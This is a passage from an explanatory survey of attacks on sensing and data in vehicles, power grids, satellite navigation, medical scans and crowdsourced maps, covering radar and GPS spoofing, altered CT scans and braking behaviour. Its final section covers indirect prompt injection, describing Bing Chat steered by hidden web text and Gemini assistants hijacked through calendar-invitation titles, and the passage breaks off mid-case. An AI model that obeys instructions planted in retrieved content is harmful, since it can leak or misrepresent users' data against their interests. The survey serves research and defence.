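Most car radars are frequency-swept, which means they transmit chirps, radio signals whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and it calculates the distance from the difference between the two frequencies. If the frequency rises at a rate S, an object at distance d produces a difference of f = 2Sd/c. At 30 metres the echo arrives 200 nanoseconds late, as with lidar, so a rise of 20 megahertz per microsecond produces a difference of 4 megahertz.

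To measure speed, the radar sends a rapid series of chirps and compares the phase of their echoes, meaning how far each wave is through its cycle. If an object moves towards or away from the radar at speed v, the phase shifts by 4πvT/λ from one chirp to the next, where T is the time between chirps and λ is the wavelength. The wavelength is about 4 millimetres, so even a tiny movement produces a measurable phase shift.

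A convincing false object must therefore have a distance and a speed that match. In *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, Komissarov (2021) achieved this in two demonstrations, making the radar detect a false emergency stop by a vehicle ahead in one and a false acceleration in the other. Like most early radar attacks, this one assumed that the attacker already knew the radar's settings.

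*MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023) removed that requirement by briefly observing the radar's signals to estimate its settings, which makes it a black-box attack. It could then add false objects, 90% of which were within 1.09 metres and 0.12 metres per second of the intended distance and speed.

The attack by Hunt and colleagues could also hide real objects from the radar, which no earlier attack on this type of radar had done. A radar reports an object only if its echo exceeds a threshold, which the radar raises where there is more noise. The attack adds noise around the target until the real echo no longer exceeds the threshold. Hunt and colleagues could also make a real object seem to move by hiding it and adding a false one. In a test with two moving cars, the victim's radar showed the attacker's car approaching when it was driving away.

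Hunt and colleagues write that small random changes to the chirps could make a radar's settings harder to predict, although no commercial car radar offered this at the time. When they tried random timing, the false objects became much less accurate, but a broader version of the removal attack still hid the target. Lidar with random timing had the same weakness.

*MadRadar* is further from a practical attack than the lidar study at 60 km/h. Its prototype did not operate at car radar frequencies, because suitable equipment was too expensive. The attacker also had to be in the same direction as the false object, and the team attacked a radar alone, with no cameras or lidar to check its readings against. The later review by Zhang and colleagues adds that both kinds of attack are limited because the attacker's signal weakens with distance. It also notes that hiding an object takes a particularly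 strong signal.

*RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey of attacks on radio-based sensing, describes a radar counterpart to the mirror, an object that reflects or absorbs radar waves in a way that changes what the radar detects. It needs no transmitter, but Hunt and colleagues point out that an attacker must design it for a particular radar configuration and cannot move the false object during the attack.

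## How a false detection does or does not become braking

Suppose forged laser echoes make a car's lidar detect a nonexistent vehicle 30 metres ahead. So far, the attacker has only added a false entry to the car's list of objects. The car brakes only if that entry survives fusion and tracking and then meets the prediction and planning software's conditions for braking.

Zhang and colleagues decide whether such an error can pass along a link in their graph by rating, among other things, how precisely the attacker controls it, how many frames it lasts and how close to the car it appears. Two experts assigned the ratings by hand, mostly as low, medium or high. Fifteen specialists in vehicle security then checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% considered the graphs correct or largely correct, but only 53% were satisfied with the treatment of uncertainty. The graph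 can therefore show where an attack is likely to fail, but it doesn't give a probability of failure.

### Fusion, tracking and prediction

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software then matches their results. In a common method described by Khan and colleagues, the software projects the lidar's 3D box onto the camera image and divides the area that the lidar and camera boxes share by the total area they cover. If the result exceeds a threshold, the software treats the two boxes as one object. The false vehicle has no matching box in the camera image. If the designer requires both sensors to agree, the software discards the false vehicle, but it also discards a real vehicle that the camera misses in the dark. If the designer accepts a detection from either sensor, the false vehicle stays in the list.

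In early fusion, the system combines the sensor data before it detects anything. A neural network learns from examples how to resolve conflicts between sensors, which makes the outcome harder to predict. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers can target the fusion step itself. For example, an attacker who alters only the lidar data can keep the false points consistent with an object the camera really sees.

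Sensor fusion can produce errors even when all the data is correct, if some of it arrives late. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second in a recorded driving scene, BEVFusion, a widely used model that combines camera and lidar data, missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

The next stage is tracking. Many trackers ignore an object until it has appeared in several frames, which removes most random errors. If a tracker requires three frames in a row, and random false detections occur independently in 1% of frames, the chance of three in a row is one in a million. An attack that works in 90% of frames passes the same test about 73% of the time. Once the tracker has accepted the false vehicle, it also fills short gaps in detection, so an intermittent attack can produce an object that seems continuous. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues let tracking raise an error's persistence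 rating from medium to high.

Gap-filling also protects real vehicles, because an attacker who wants to erase one must keep it undetected until the tracker drops it. But an attacker may be able to disrupt tracking without erasing anything. In another experiment on recorded data, Zhang and colleagues switched a nearby vehicle's label from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history and started a new track, which was too short for the prediction software to use. The system still detected the vehicle but had no forecast of its path.

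Prediction can make a distant error more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues consider it difficult to create a false vehicle within 5 metres of a modern lidar. A false vehicle further away may be enough to cause braking if it seems to be moving into the car's path, because the planner may react to the predicted conflict. The attacker must keep the false movement consistent over many frames. An earlier attack on prediction software was much harder to carry out over six frames than in one.

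Simple features of real driving software can stop such an attack. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, smooths the paths of tracked objects and may make no prediction for an object that is hardly moving. It uses its neural prediction model only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Zhang and colleagues point out that one published attack relied on small errors in the position of a parked car, and that Apollo would make no prediction for such a car. Researchers who attack only the neural model can therefore overestimate the danger to the complete system.

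### What the brake controller does

Automatic emergency braking commonly depends on the time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If the system brakes at a threshold of 1.2 seconds, a stationary false vehicle triggers braking at 32 metres when the car is travelling at 60 mph, but only at 11 metres at 20 mph. The false vehicle in the example, 30 metres ahead, would therefore make the faster car brake immediately. If the false vehicle seemed to move at the same speed as the car, it would not trigger braking, because the gap would never close.

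Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, used this threshold in a driving simulator. They tested an emergency braking controller and an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. They altered the detector's output to imitate the errors that physical attacks cause, without reproducing the attacks themselves. They then compared the results with 720 normal runs across six traffic scenarios.

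A false obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. In nearly three quarters of these cases, the obstacle had lasted less than 0.3 seconds. A car braking at 6.5 metres per second squared for 0.3 seconds slows by only about 4 mph, so a brief false obstacle need not cause much harm if the controller releases the brakes as soon as it disappears. Ganiuly and colleagues describe a controller that does not reverse emergency braking once it has decided to brake, which makes the same error more dangerous.

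Losing the vehicle ahead from the detector's output for more than 0.4 seconds caused a collision in 27.3% of highway runs. The controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared, and began braking 0.6 seconds later than normal. Detections that flickered on and off made the car repeatedly brake and accelerate in 52.4% of runs.

Ganiuly and colleagues then added safeguards to the controller without changing the detector. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames reduced false emergency braking by 63.7%. This is slightly below the share of false obstacles that lasted less than 0.3 seconds, which would be expected if the rule removed most of the brief ones and few of the others. The rule also delays braking for real obstacles. At ten frames a second, the third frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 60 mph travels more than 5 metres in that time.

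Another safeguard slowed the car whenever its detections became unstable. It cut the collision rate for vanishing vehicles from 27.3% to 9.4% and increased average travel time by 6.8%. With all the safeguards on, collisions across all scenarios fell by 68.9%, but false emergency braking fell by 54.1%, a smaller drop than with the three-frame rule alone. Ganiuly and colleagues do not explain the difference, though the two figures may cover different sets of runs.

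These percentages depend on how often and for how long the researchers inserted errors, so they do not estimate the success rate of a real attack. The controllers were also deliberately simple. It is unclear why emergency braking, which should start when the time to collision reaches 1.2 seconds, occurred in 6.1% of the normal runs, where that time never fell below 1.6 seconds. Perhaps the controller acted on estimates that differed from the true values. The comparison between controllers with and without safeguards is more informative than any single rate, because both faced the same scenarios.

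### Spatial memorisation of road signs

A car can discard its record of an obstacle once the obstacle is gone, but it may need to act on a road sign that it can no longer detect. This affects how easily an attacker can hide or fake a sign. The commercial tests by Wang and colleagues, in which 28 of 30 combinations failed, covered stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. The team drove four car models from 2023 or 2024 past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure. It judged success by whether the car displayed the sign to the driver, so the tests did not measure braking.

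Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car model, and both worked in all three runs. In their original papers, these methods had transferred to other academic models only 18.9% and 46.1% of the time. The method with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed against all four cars, although its inventors had reported success against an unidentified commercial vehicle. Results on academic models were therefore a poor guide to which attacks would work on these cars. Three runs per combination is also a very small sample. An attack that succeeds 63% of the time would fail all three runs about 5% of the time.

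Wang and colleagues tested how long the cars kept a sign in memory by showing one to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hiding it for up to a minute, and then driving past the place where it had been. Three of the four car models still responded as if the sign were there. The team calls this spatial memorisation, and it lasts longer than ordinary object tracking, which typically retains an object for less than three seconds.

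The effect on an attack depends on how many chances the car has to memorise the sign. If a sign is detectable over a distance d, the car travels at speed v and memorisation takes t seconds, there are about m = d/(vt) such moments. Let p be the attack's chance of success at each one. If the moments are independent, then

- the chance of hiding a real sign throughout is p^m
- the chance of making the car memorise a fake sign at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^m.

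Suppose an attack has an independent 50% chance of success at each of five moments. Hiding a real sign requires success at all five, which happens 3.1% of the time, while getting a fake sign accepted requires only one success, which happens 96.9% of the time. Measuring only the share of frames in which the attack succeeded would give 50% for both attacks.

Treating the moments as independent is a simplification, because the same sticker in the same light tends to succeed or fail at several moments in a row. If all five moments always had the same outcome, both attacks would succeed 50% of the time, so the true gap between them probably lies between zero and 93.8 percentage points.

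Success also varies with distance, and a hiding attack can fail because it works poorly over one part of the approach. One white-box attack hid a stop sign in every frame beyond 25 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. It averaged 56.8% over all distances, but Wang and colleagues estimate that it would hide the sign from a car with spatial memorisation only 6.6% of the time. Another white-box attack averaged 87.1%, with an estimated success rate of 45.1% against such a car. Memorisation therefore weakens a strong white-box attack but doesn't necessarily defeat it.

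The researchers behind the stronger hiding attack also developed a fake-sign attack. In white-box tests, the fake sign worked in only about a third as many frames as the hiding attack, but its estimated success rate against a car with memory was 87.6%. When Wang and colleagues transferred the two attacks to other models, the estimates were 64.2% for the fake sign and 12.4% for hiding. These figures come from academic models and a formula. The team tried only hiding attacks on the commercial cars, so the study doesn't show how often a fake sign would work on them.

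Memory cannot fully explain why the commercial cars did so well. The only model that was fooled had memory, and the only model without memory resisted all six attacks the team tried on it. The low speed may also have helped. At 5 mph, a car spends six times as long approaching a sign as it does at 30 mph, so it has about six times as many chances to detect the sign.

### Hijacking a car's route

Some newer driving models are end-to-end, meaning they turn camera images and navigation data directly into a planned path. They have no separate list of objects that a designer could check for false entries. Zhang and colleagues leave such systems out of their graph. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses the direct connection between inputs and path to lead a car to the wrong destination without making it brake or crash.

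The attacker drives in front of the victim in a car with a screen on the back. The screen displays patterns that the researchers computed in advance to shift the victim's planned path slightly. A rear-facing camera films the victim's response, and the attacker's software uses it to choose the next pattern. The victim keeps steering back toward its own route, so the attacker has to keep shifting its path until the victim reaches the destination the attacker chose.

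Sun and colleagues tested the attack in closed loop in the CARLA simulator. Their targets were SimLingo, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and TCP, a smaller model without a language component. The attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes for each model, but less often on routes with more intersections:

| Intersections on the route | SimLingo hijacked | TCP hijacked |
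|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

After the pattern changed, SimLingo steered in the intended direction only 73.3% of the time and TCP 78.8%. That failure rate would ruin an attempt to hide a sign, but the route attacker can see when the victim has not responded and try again, which makes the overall result fairly reliable.

Sun and colleagues attribute most of the failed attacks to traffic, red lights, narrow roads and crashes of the simulator software, so the failures do not show that the driving models resisted the attack. The tests also leave open whether someone could divert a commercial robotaxi, since both models depended mainly on a front camera and the physical test used a hobby-sized car indoors. Sun and colleagues also assume that the passenger does not notice the wrong route. A robotaxi company could detect the first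 wrong turn by comparing the car's position with its planned route.

### Braking for nothing or failing to brake

A designer can reduce false braking by making the car wait for more evidence, but a faster car has to decide earlier. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so it must start braking for a stationary obstacle at least v/(2a) before it would hit the obstacle at its current speed. On a dry road, with a equal to 8 metres per second squared, that is 11 metres and 0.8 seconds at 30 mph, and 45 metres and 1.7 seconds at 60 mph. An obstacle 45 metres away takes up fewer pixels in the camera image and returns fewer lidar points than one 11 metres away, so the faster car must decide on weaker evidence.

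Cars and trucks already brake when nothing is in their way, even without an attacker. The regulator NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2023 after 18 complaints that certain Freightliner trucks had braked with no obstacle in the road. Some stopped completely in their lane. The investigation was still open in November 2026, according to *NHTSA*, an article in Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers. Drivers have also blamed false braking on the shadows of overpasses and on guardrails along curves. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* recounts how a truck jackknifed and nearly hit a median after its emergency brakes came on falsely on a snowy Michigan highway.

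These reports show that unprovoked braking happens and can be dangerous, but not how often it happens. Calculating a rate would require the miles driven and an estimate of unreported incidents. The complaints concern heavy trucks, which can weigh 80,000 pounds and handle differently from cars, so they provide little information about the risk in a passenger car.

Failing to brake can also injure or kill people. In May 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule requiring automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles, and estimated that it would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. It must also brake automatically for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph and with a pedestrian at up to 45 mph, and detect pedestrians in both daylight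 and darkness. Almost all new light vehicles already have automatic emergency braking, but the rule sets a higher standard.

The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, has opposed the rule, saying it would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without doing much for safety. The group challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February.

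On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced the proposal, but the 2029 deadline applies until the agency adopts a final change. NHTSA's preliminary tests of 2025 models suggest that current systems cannot consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency has also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking.

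Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and said it would further endanger road users (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The group found the delay especially puzzling because the government is trying to speed up the introduction of autonomous vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking. Both sides have a reasonable concern. More time could let carmakers reduce both missed obstacles and false alarms by improving the sensors and detectors, but if they only change the braking threshold, they will reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

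NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) tests for false braking in only two situations, both ordinary ones, driving over a steel plate and driving between two parked vehicles. A car could pass both tests and still brake for a projected pedestrian or a forged echo. The 2026 proposal would add a procedure to check that the system can detect a malfunction and warn the driver. An attack through the sensors might not trigger that warning, because every component could be working as designed.

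## Falsified measurements, positions and records

An attacker can falsify the data a system receives about its surroundings without changing the surroundings themselves. The false data may be a meter reading, a satellite signal, a stored medical scan or a stream of reports from phones. Engineers expected bad data long before they worried about attackers, because meters and receivers also fail on their own. Many systems therefore check whether their measurements are consistent.

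### How a residual check works

The system first estimates its state, meaning the quantities it needs, from all the measurements together. It then calculates what each measurement would be if that estimate were correct. The difference between the actual and predicted values is the residual, and large residuals trigger an alarm.

Electricity grids use this method because a control centre cannot measure everything it needs to know. In a simplified linear model, the measurements are

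z = Hx + e

where z is a list of m meter readings, x is a list of n unknown state variables, and e is the meters' random error. The matrix H describes how the readings depend on the state, and follows from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The control centre calculates the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best and raises an alarm if the overall size of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold. This size is the square root of the sum of the squared residuals.

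Suppose that three equally accurate meters measure x1, x2 and the difference x1 − x2, and that they read 10, 6 and 4. These readings are consistent. If an attacker changes the first one to 12, the best-fitting estimate becomes 11.33 for x1 and 6.67 for x2, and each reading differs from its estimated value by 0.67. The overall residual is about 1.15. If the standard deviation of the meters' errors is 0.5, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is 0.98, so the control centre gets an alarm. It cannot tell which meter is wrong, though, because all three residuals are the same size.

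Now suppose the attacker also changes the third reading, so that the meters show 12, 6 and 6. The estimate is 12 for x1 and 6 for x2, which predicts all three readings exactly. The residual is zero, so no threshold would detect the change.

### Errors that leave no residual

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works in general. If the attacker adds an error a = Hc to the readings, where c is any list of changes to the state variables, the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residual is

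z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the same as before the attack. In the example, c is (2, 0) and a is (2, 0, 2). Existing methods had assumed that bad measurements usually produce large residuals. That is reasonable for random faults, but an attacker can choose readings that would be correct for a different state of the grid.

To do this, the attacker must know H and control every meter for which a is not zero. In the example, the attacker needs to control two meters, and any two will do. An attacker who controls only the first two can add 2 to both, because their difference stays the same. In general, an attacker who knows H and controls any m − n + 1 meters can always find an undetectable attack. For the largest grid model that Liu and colleagues tested, with 1,122 measurements and 299 state variables, this is 824 meters.

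An attacker who can choose which meters to compromise needs far fewer of them. Most readings depend on only a few nearby state variables, so four meters were enough for an undetectable attack on each of the five grid models tested. In most cases, an attacker needed at most ten meters to change one particular state variable by a chosen amount without changing the others.

These were simulations, and they relied on the strong assumption that the attacker knows H. In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that the grid's configuration changes often because of maintenance and unexpected outages, and that normally only the control centre knows it. Many meters are in protected substations, and an experienced operator might notice that something is wrong. The linear model also becomes less accurate on large grids. However, the attacker's error need not equal Hc exactly,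 because the check has to allow for ordinary measurement error and can therefore miss a small mismatch.

### Satellite spoofing and sensor fusion

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the time signals take to arrive from several satellites. *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction* (2022) treats GPS spoofing as a kind of false-data injection because it lets an attacker control the position the receiver reports. Ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no proof of origin and are very weak after travelling more than 20,000 kilometres, so a stronger forged signal can replace them. Unlike lidar spoofing, which makes a car detect false obstacles, satellite spoofing makes it miscalculate its own position.

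A self-driving car needs to know its position to within centimetres, so it usually combines GPS with inertial sensors and with lidar scans that it matches to a stored map. The usual method is a Kalman filter, which predicts the car's position from its movement and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. In one dimension, the correction is

new estimate = x + K(z − x), with K = P/(P + R)

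where x is the predicted position, z the measured one, P the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the measurement. The less certain the filter is of its own prediction, the more it moves towards the measurement. It also applies a residual check, commonly rejecting a measurement if (z − x)²/(P + R) exceeds 3.84.

This check is weakest when the filter's prediction is uncertain. Suppose the GPS reading has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the largest false offset that passes the check is about 22 centimetres, and it moves the estimate by about 4 centimetres. If the prediction's standard deviation is 20 centimetres, an offset of about 44 centimetres passes and moves the estimate by about 35 centimetres, roughly eight times as far.

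### FusionRipper

In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested how well sensor fusion in the positioning software from Baidu's Apollo resists GPS spoofing. They first searched for the most damaging sequence of false positions in each ten-second window of a recorded drive. In 71% of the windows, even the worst sequence moved the estimated position by less than 50 centimetres. Forcing a car off a local road takes an error of about 90 centimetres, and forcing it into the oncoming lane takes 2.4 metres. Lidar positions arrived five times as often as GPS positions and kept pulling the estimate back.

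In 14% of the windows, however, the error grew exponentially and passed 2 metres. This tended to happen when both the filter and the lidar matching were uncertain. Once the false GPS positions had moved the estimate far enough, the filter rejected the correct lidar position as an outlier. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. It never occurred with artificial data free of sensor noise, where the largest error was 7.6 centimetres.

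An attacker outside the car cannot see when the filter's estimate is uncertain, so the FusionRipper attack has two stages. The attacker first follows the car and adds a small constant error to its GPS position until the car visibly drifts, which suggests that the filter is vulnerable. The attacker then increases the error rapidly. The car steers to correct a deviation that does not exist, and so moves in the opposite direction to the false position.

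Both stages matter, as a comparison on the Apollo recording shows. Each attack could last up to two minutes:

| Attack | Off the road | Into the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| FusionRipper | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Constant error only | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Growing error only | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Random errors | 3.7% | 0.2% |

FusionRipper forced the position estimate off the road for at least 97% of the possible starting moments, and into the oncoming lane for at least 91.3%. These figures come from only six recorded drives and use the best attack settings for each, which an attacker would not know in advance. When the team chose the settings from other drives, average success fell to 84.2% for leaving the road and 80.7% for entering the oncoming lane.

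In a simulator, a car running the complete Apollo system hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. The tests did not involve driving a real car. Apollo's was the only production-grade fusion software the team could obtain, so the tests do not show how the positioning software of a company such as Waymo would respond. But the weakness comes from the general design of the Kalman filter, which many other systems also use.

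### Checking the position against the road

A car's camera can detect that the car is leaving its lane even when its estimated position is wrong. Self-driving systems generally did not use lane markings to estimate position, because the markings show only where the car is within its lane. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, used the markings as an independent check. Their defence, LD³, stops the car within its lane when the camera's reading differs too much from the position estimated by combining sensor data.

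On recorded drives, LD³ detected every attack and raised no false alarms. The team also tested it on a car-sized self-driving vehicle. Without LD³, the vehicle left its lane and a person had to stop it. With LD³, it stopped near the lane's centre. LD³ leaves roads without markings unprotected, but only 15 of the 1,813 attack attempts in the recordings succeeded there, because the attacker cannot choose where the filter becomes vulnerable.

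The team did not test an attacker who spoofs the GPS and deceives the lane camera at the same time, which it considered too difficult at present. Stopping in a motorway lane also risks a rear-end collision and lets an attacker disable the car. In *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) try to avoid these risks by using the camera and a detailed map to correct the car's position as well as detect the attack. They tested the method in a simulator and on a public dataset.

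Other researchers have focused on slow attacks, in which every individual position looks reasonable. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) compares the distance a car has travelled according to satellites with the distance measured by its own motion sensors, and tracks how the difference changes over time. The detector beat the other models tested on two of three datasets. On one of these, it detected the start of both attacks within four measurements, but two cases are too few to establish how quickly it usually responds.

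A skilled attacker could also make the false route match the car's movements and the road network. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) warns that such an attack could evade checks that only compare distances. It proposes comparing the manoeuvre implied by the satellite data, such as a turn, with what the cameras show.

### Interference with ships and aircraft

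Interference with satellite navigation is common outside the laboratory, although the recorded cases below were not aimed at AI systems. Armed forces use it mainly against drones and missiles, and civilian vehicles nearby receive the same signals. Many reports group spoofing with jamming, which drowns out the real signal without supplying a false position.

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, interference disrupted the navigation of more than 1,100 commercial ships in the Gulf region and made some appear to be at airports or at a nuclear power plant (Hunt, *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, 2026). In the same region, 5,381 flights reported spoofing in March, up from 99 in February (Gazeta, *A guerra invisível que está confundindo sinais de GPS*). The airline association IATA estimated 59 losses of GPS per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in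 2022 (Press Trust of India, *Rising GPS interference incidents raise safety concerns for pilots*, 2025).

False positions can have serious consequences even with a trained crew on board. In May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea after its displayed position had jumped hundreds of miles, and the salvage took more than five weeks, according to Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*. False positions also spread to other equipment, causing false terrain warnings in some aircraft flying at a safe altitude. Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (2026) quotes a pilots' representative who fears that crews will stop trusting these warnings.

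These incidents show that false signals reach civilian receivers in large numbers. They are little evidence about FusionRipper, which needs a small and carefully timed error in one car's position. Most of the recorded interference is cruder, and a system that checked its position against other sensors could often reject it.

### Altered medical scans

An attacker can also alter the record after the measurement is complete. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues did this to CT scans, the three-dimensional X-ray images that doctors use to look for lung cancer. They trained two neural networks to fill in a small missing block of a scan, one with tumour tissue and the other with healthy tissue. The attack could therefore add or remove a cancer while leaving the rest of the scan unchanged.

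Three radiologists who did not know about the attack diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with a false tumour. They declared the patient healthy in 94% of the scans where the networks had removed a real one. The team then told them about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. The false tumours still misled them 60% of the time and the removals 87%. Those two rates are imprecise because only ten of the scans were altered, but the warning clearly did not solve the problem. An automated lung-cancer screening model classified the false tumours as real every time.

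With a hospital's permission, the team also showed that an intruder could intercept scans on the hospital's internal network, where they were unencrypted. The experiment did not follow any diagnosis through to treatment. A doctor would normally order further tests before operating on a suspected tumour, and those tests could reveal that the tumour was fake. Erasing a real tumour from a scan is more dangerous in this respect, because a patient whose scan looks clear may get no further tests.

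Later researchers have tried to detect altered scans from the image alone. *Back-in-Time Diffusion* (2024), from a group that included Mirsky, achieved an average AUC of 0.90 for added tumours and 0.96 for removed ones, compared with 0.79 and 0.91 for the best earlier detectors of its kind. Those figures may still be too low for routine use. If one scan in 10,000 is fake, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 100 genuine scans for every fake one present.

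### A traffic jam made of phones

Some systems collect their data from the public, so an attacker can contribute false data. Google Maps estimates traffic partly from the movement of phones. In 2020, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert published a video of himself pulling a handcart with 99 phones running Google Maps through nearly empty streets. The slow cluster of phones looked like a queue of cars, so the map changed the street from green to red, its colour for heavy traffic. This could lead the navigation software to send drivers another way.

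The phones were all genuine and were moving slowly along that street. Google's error was to infer that each slow phone belonged to a car in traffic. Google responded with a joke about carts and camels, and said it could already distinguish cars from motorcycles in several countries. Weckert's project was an artwork, not a controlled experiment, and he did not measure how many drivers changed their route.

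Researchers had already shown that simulated phones can fake traffic. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2016) used simulated devices to report false congestion on Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, and make it reroute traffic. The paper proposes a defence in which real phones record which other phones they have physically been near. Over time, these records link real devices into a network that simulated ones cannot easily join. Weckert's phones were real, so they could have formed such links, at least with one another. *Sybil-Based Attacks on Google Maps* (2022) found that simulated devices could also distort the information that Google Maps displays.

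### Authentication, redundancy and plausibility

Digital signatures would stop some of these attacks. If a CT scanner signed each scan and the radiologist's computer checked the signature, the computer would detect any change made in between, with practically no false alarms. The same method protects a meter reading on its way to the control centre. But a signature protects data only from the moment of signing. A meter that someone has physically tampered with will sign its false reading, and Weckert's phones could have signed every report. A valid signature on a document also doesn't mean that a language model should follow the document's instructions.

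The signature on a satellite signal would have to come from the satellite. A scheme called Chimera would add such authentication to civilian GPS, but it confirms the signal only at intervals, so a vehicle needs other sensors in between. *Spoofing-Resilient LiDAR-GPS Factor Graph Localization with Chimera Authentication* (2023) uses lidar for this. Authentication prevents an attacker from inventing a signal but not necessarily from recording a real one and sending it again later, as Shen and colleagues note. The content would still be authentic, but the receiver calculates distance from the arrival time, so a delay of 100 nanoseconds makes a satellite seem 30 metres further away.

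Redundancy helps if the attacker cannot reach all the sources. In the earlier example, adding a fourth meter that measures x1 + x2 raises the number of meters an attacker must control from two to three. Adding a second GPS receiver to a car helps much less, because both receivers pick up the same forged signal. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) similarly argues that extra sensors protect against random failures but not against an attack designed for that type of sensor. Lane markings are useful against FusionRipper because a forged satellite signal does not affect them.

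Plausibility checks compare readings with what is physically possible. On January 29, 2026, GPS failed off the coast of California, probably because of a test, and one container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots (Haley and Goward, 2026, *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*). Software could reject that reading immediately, since no container ship can travel at even half that speed. A careful attacker would avoid such jumps. A false position that drifts sideways by 10 centimetres per second adds only about 0.2 mph to a car's apparent speed, but after 30 seconds it is 3 metres off. When Shen and colleagues adapted a check of this kind from drones and small robots to cars, it performed little better than guessing, partly because an error of less than half a metre can take a car out of its lane.

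## Text that the system reads as an instruction

Plausibility checks and signatures can expose false or altered data, but they help little when a system reads a text correctly and then obeys it. For example, an email that tells an assistant to forward the user's messages may be stored exactly as the sender wrote it, so these checks would find no alteration or measurement error.

### Orders and data in one sequence

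A large language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The sequence usually contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the system has retrieved, such as a web page or a list of meetings. Developers can mark where each part begins, but the same network processes the markers and the text, and every part can influence the output. Training makes the model more likely to follow the user's instructions than instructions in a web page, but this learned tendency can fail. By contrast, an ordinary calendar program stores a meeting's title as data and never runs it as a command.

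Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks that exploit this weakness. The attacker places an instruction in content the system is likely to retrieve, and the model follows it while doing a task for someone else. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the chatbot. Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted text to running a stranger's code.

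Researchers attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based chatbot, through the web page open in the user's browser, which the chatbot could read. Text on the page could change the chatbot's behaviour even if a human visitor couldn't see it. In some cases the chatbot searched for evidence to support the attacker's claim or misrepresented what it found. The attacker needed no gradients or substitute models, because the attack was written in plain language.

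People now plant such text on public websites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google searched an archive of 2 to 3 billion web pages a month and found pranks, attempts to manipulate search results, and instructions to steal data or delete files. The security company Forcepoint also found text designed to make AI agents send money. The number of malicious cases Google found rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though most of these attempts may have failed. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites.

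### A calendar invitation that opened the windows

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used calendar invitations to operate devices in a home. They attacked three assistants based on Google's Gemini models: the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant. The attacker needed a laptop and the victim's email address, but no knowledge of the model's internals.

The instruction was in the title of the invitation. Depending on the user's settings, Google Calendar can add an invitation from anyone, so the victim may not have had to accept it. When the victim asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant retrieved the title along with those of the other meetings.

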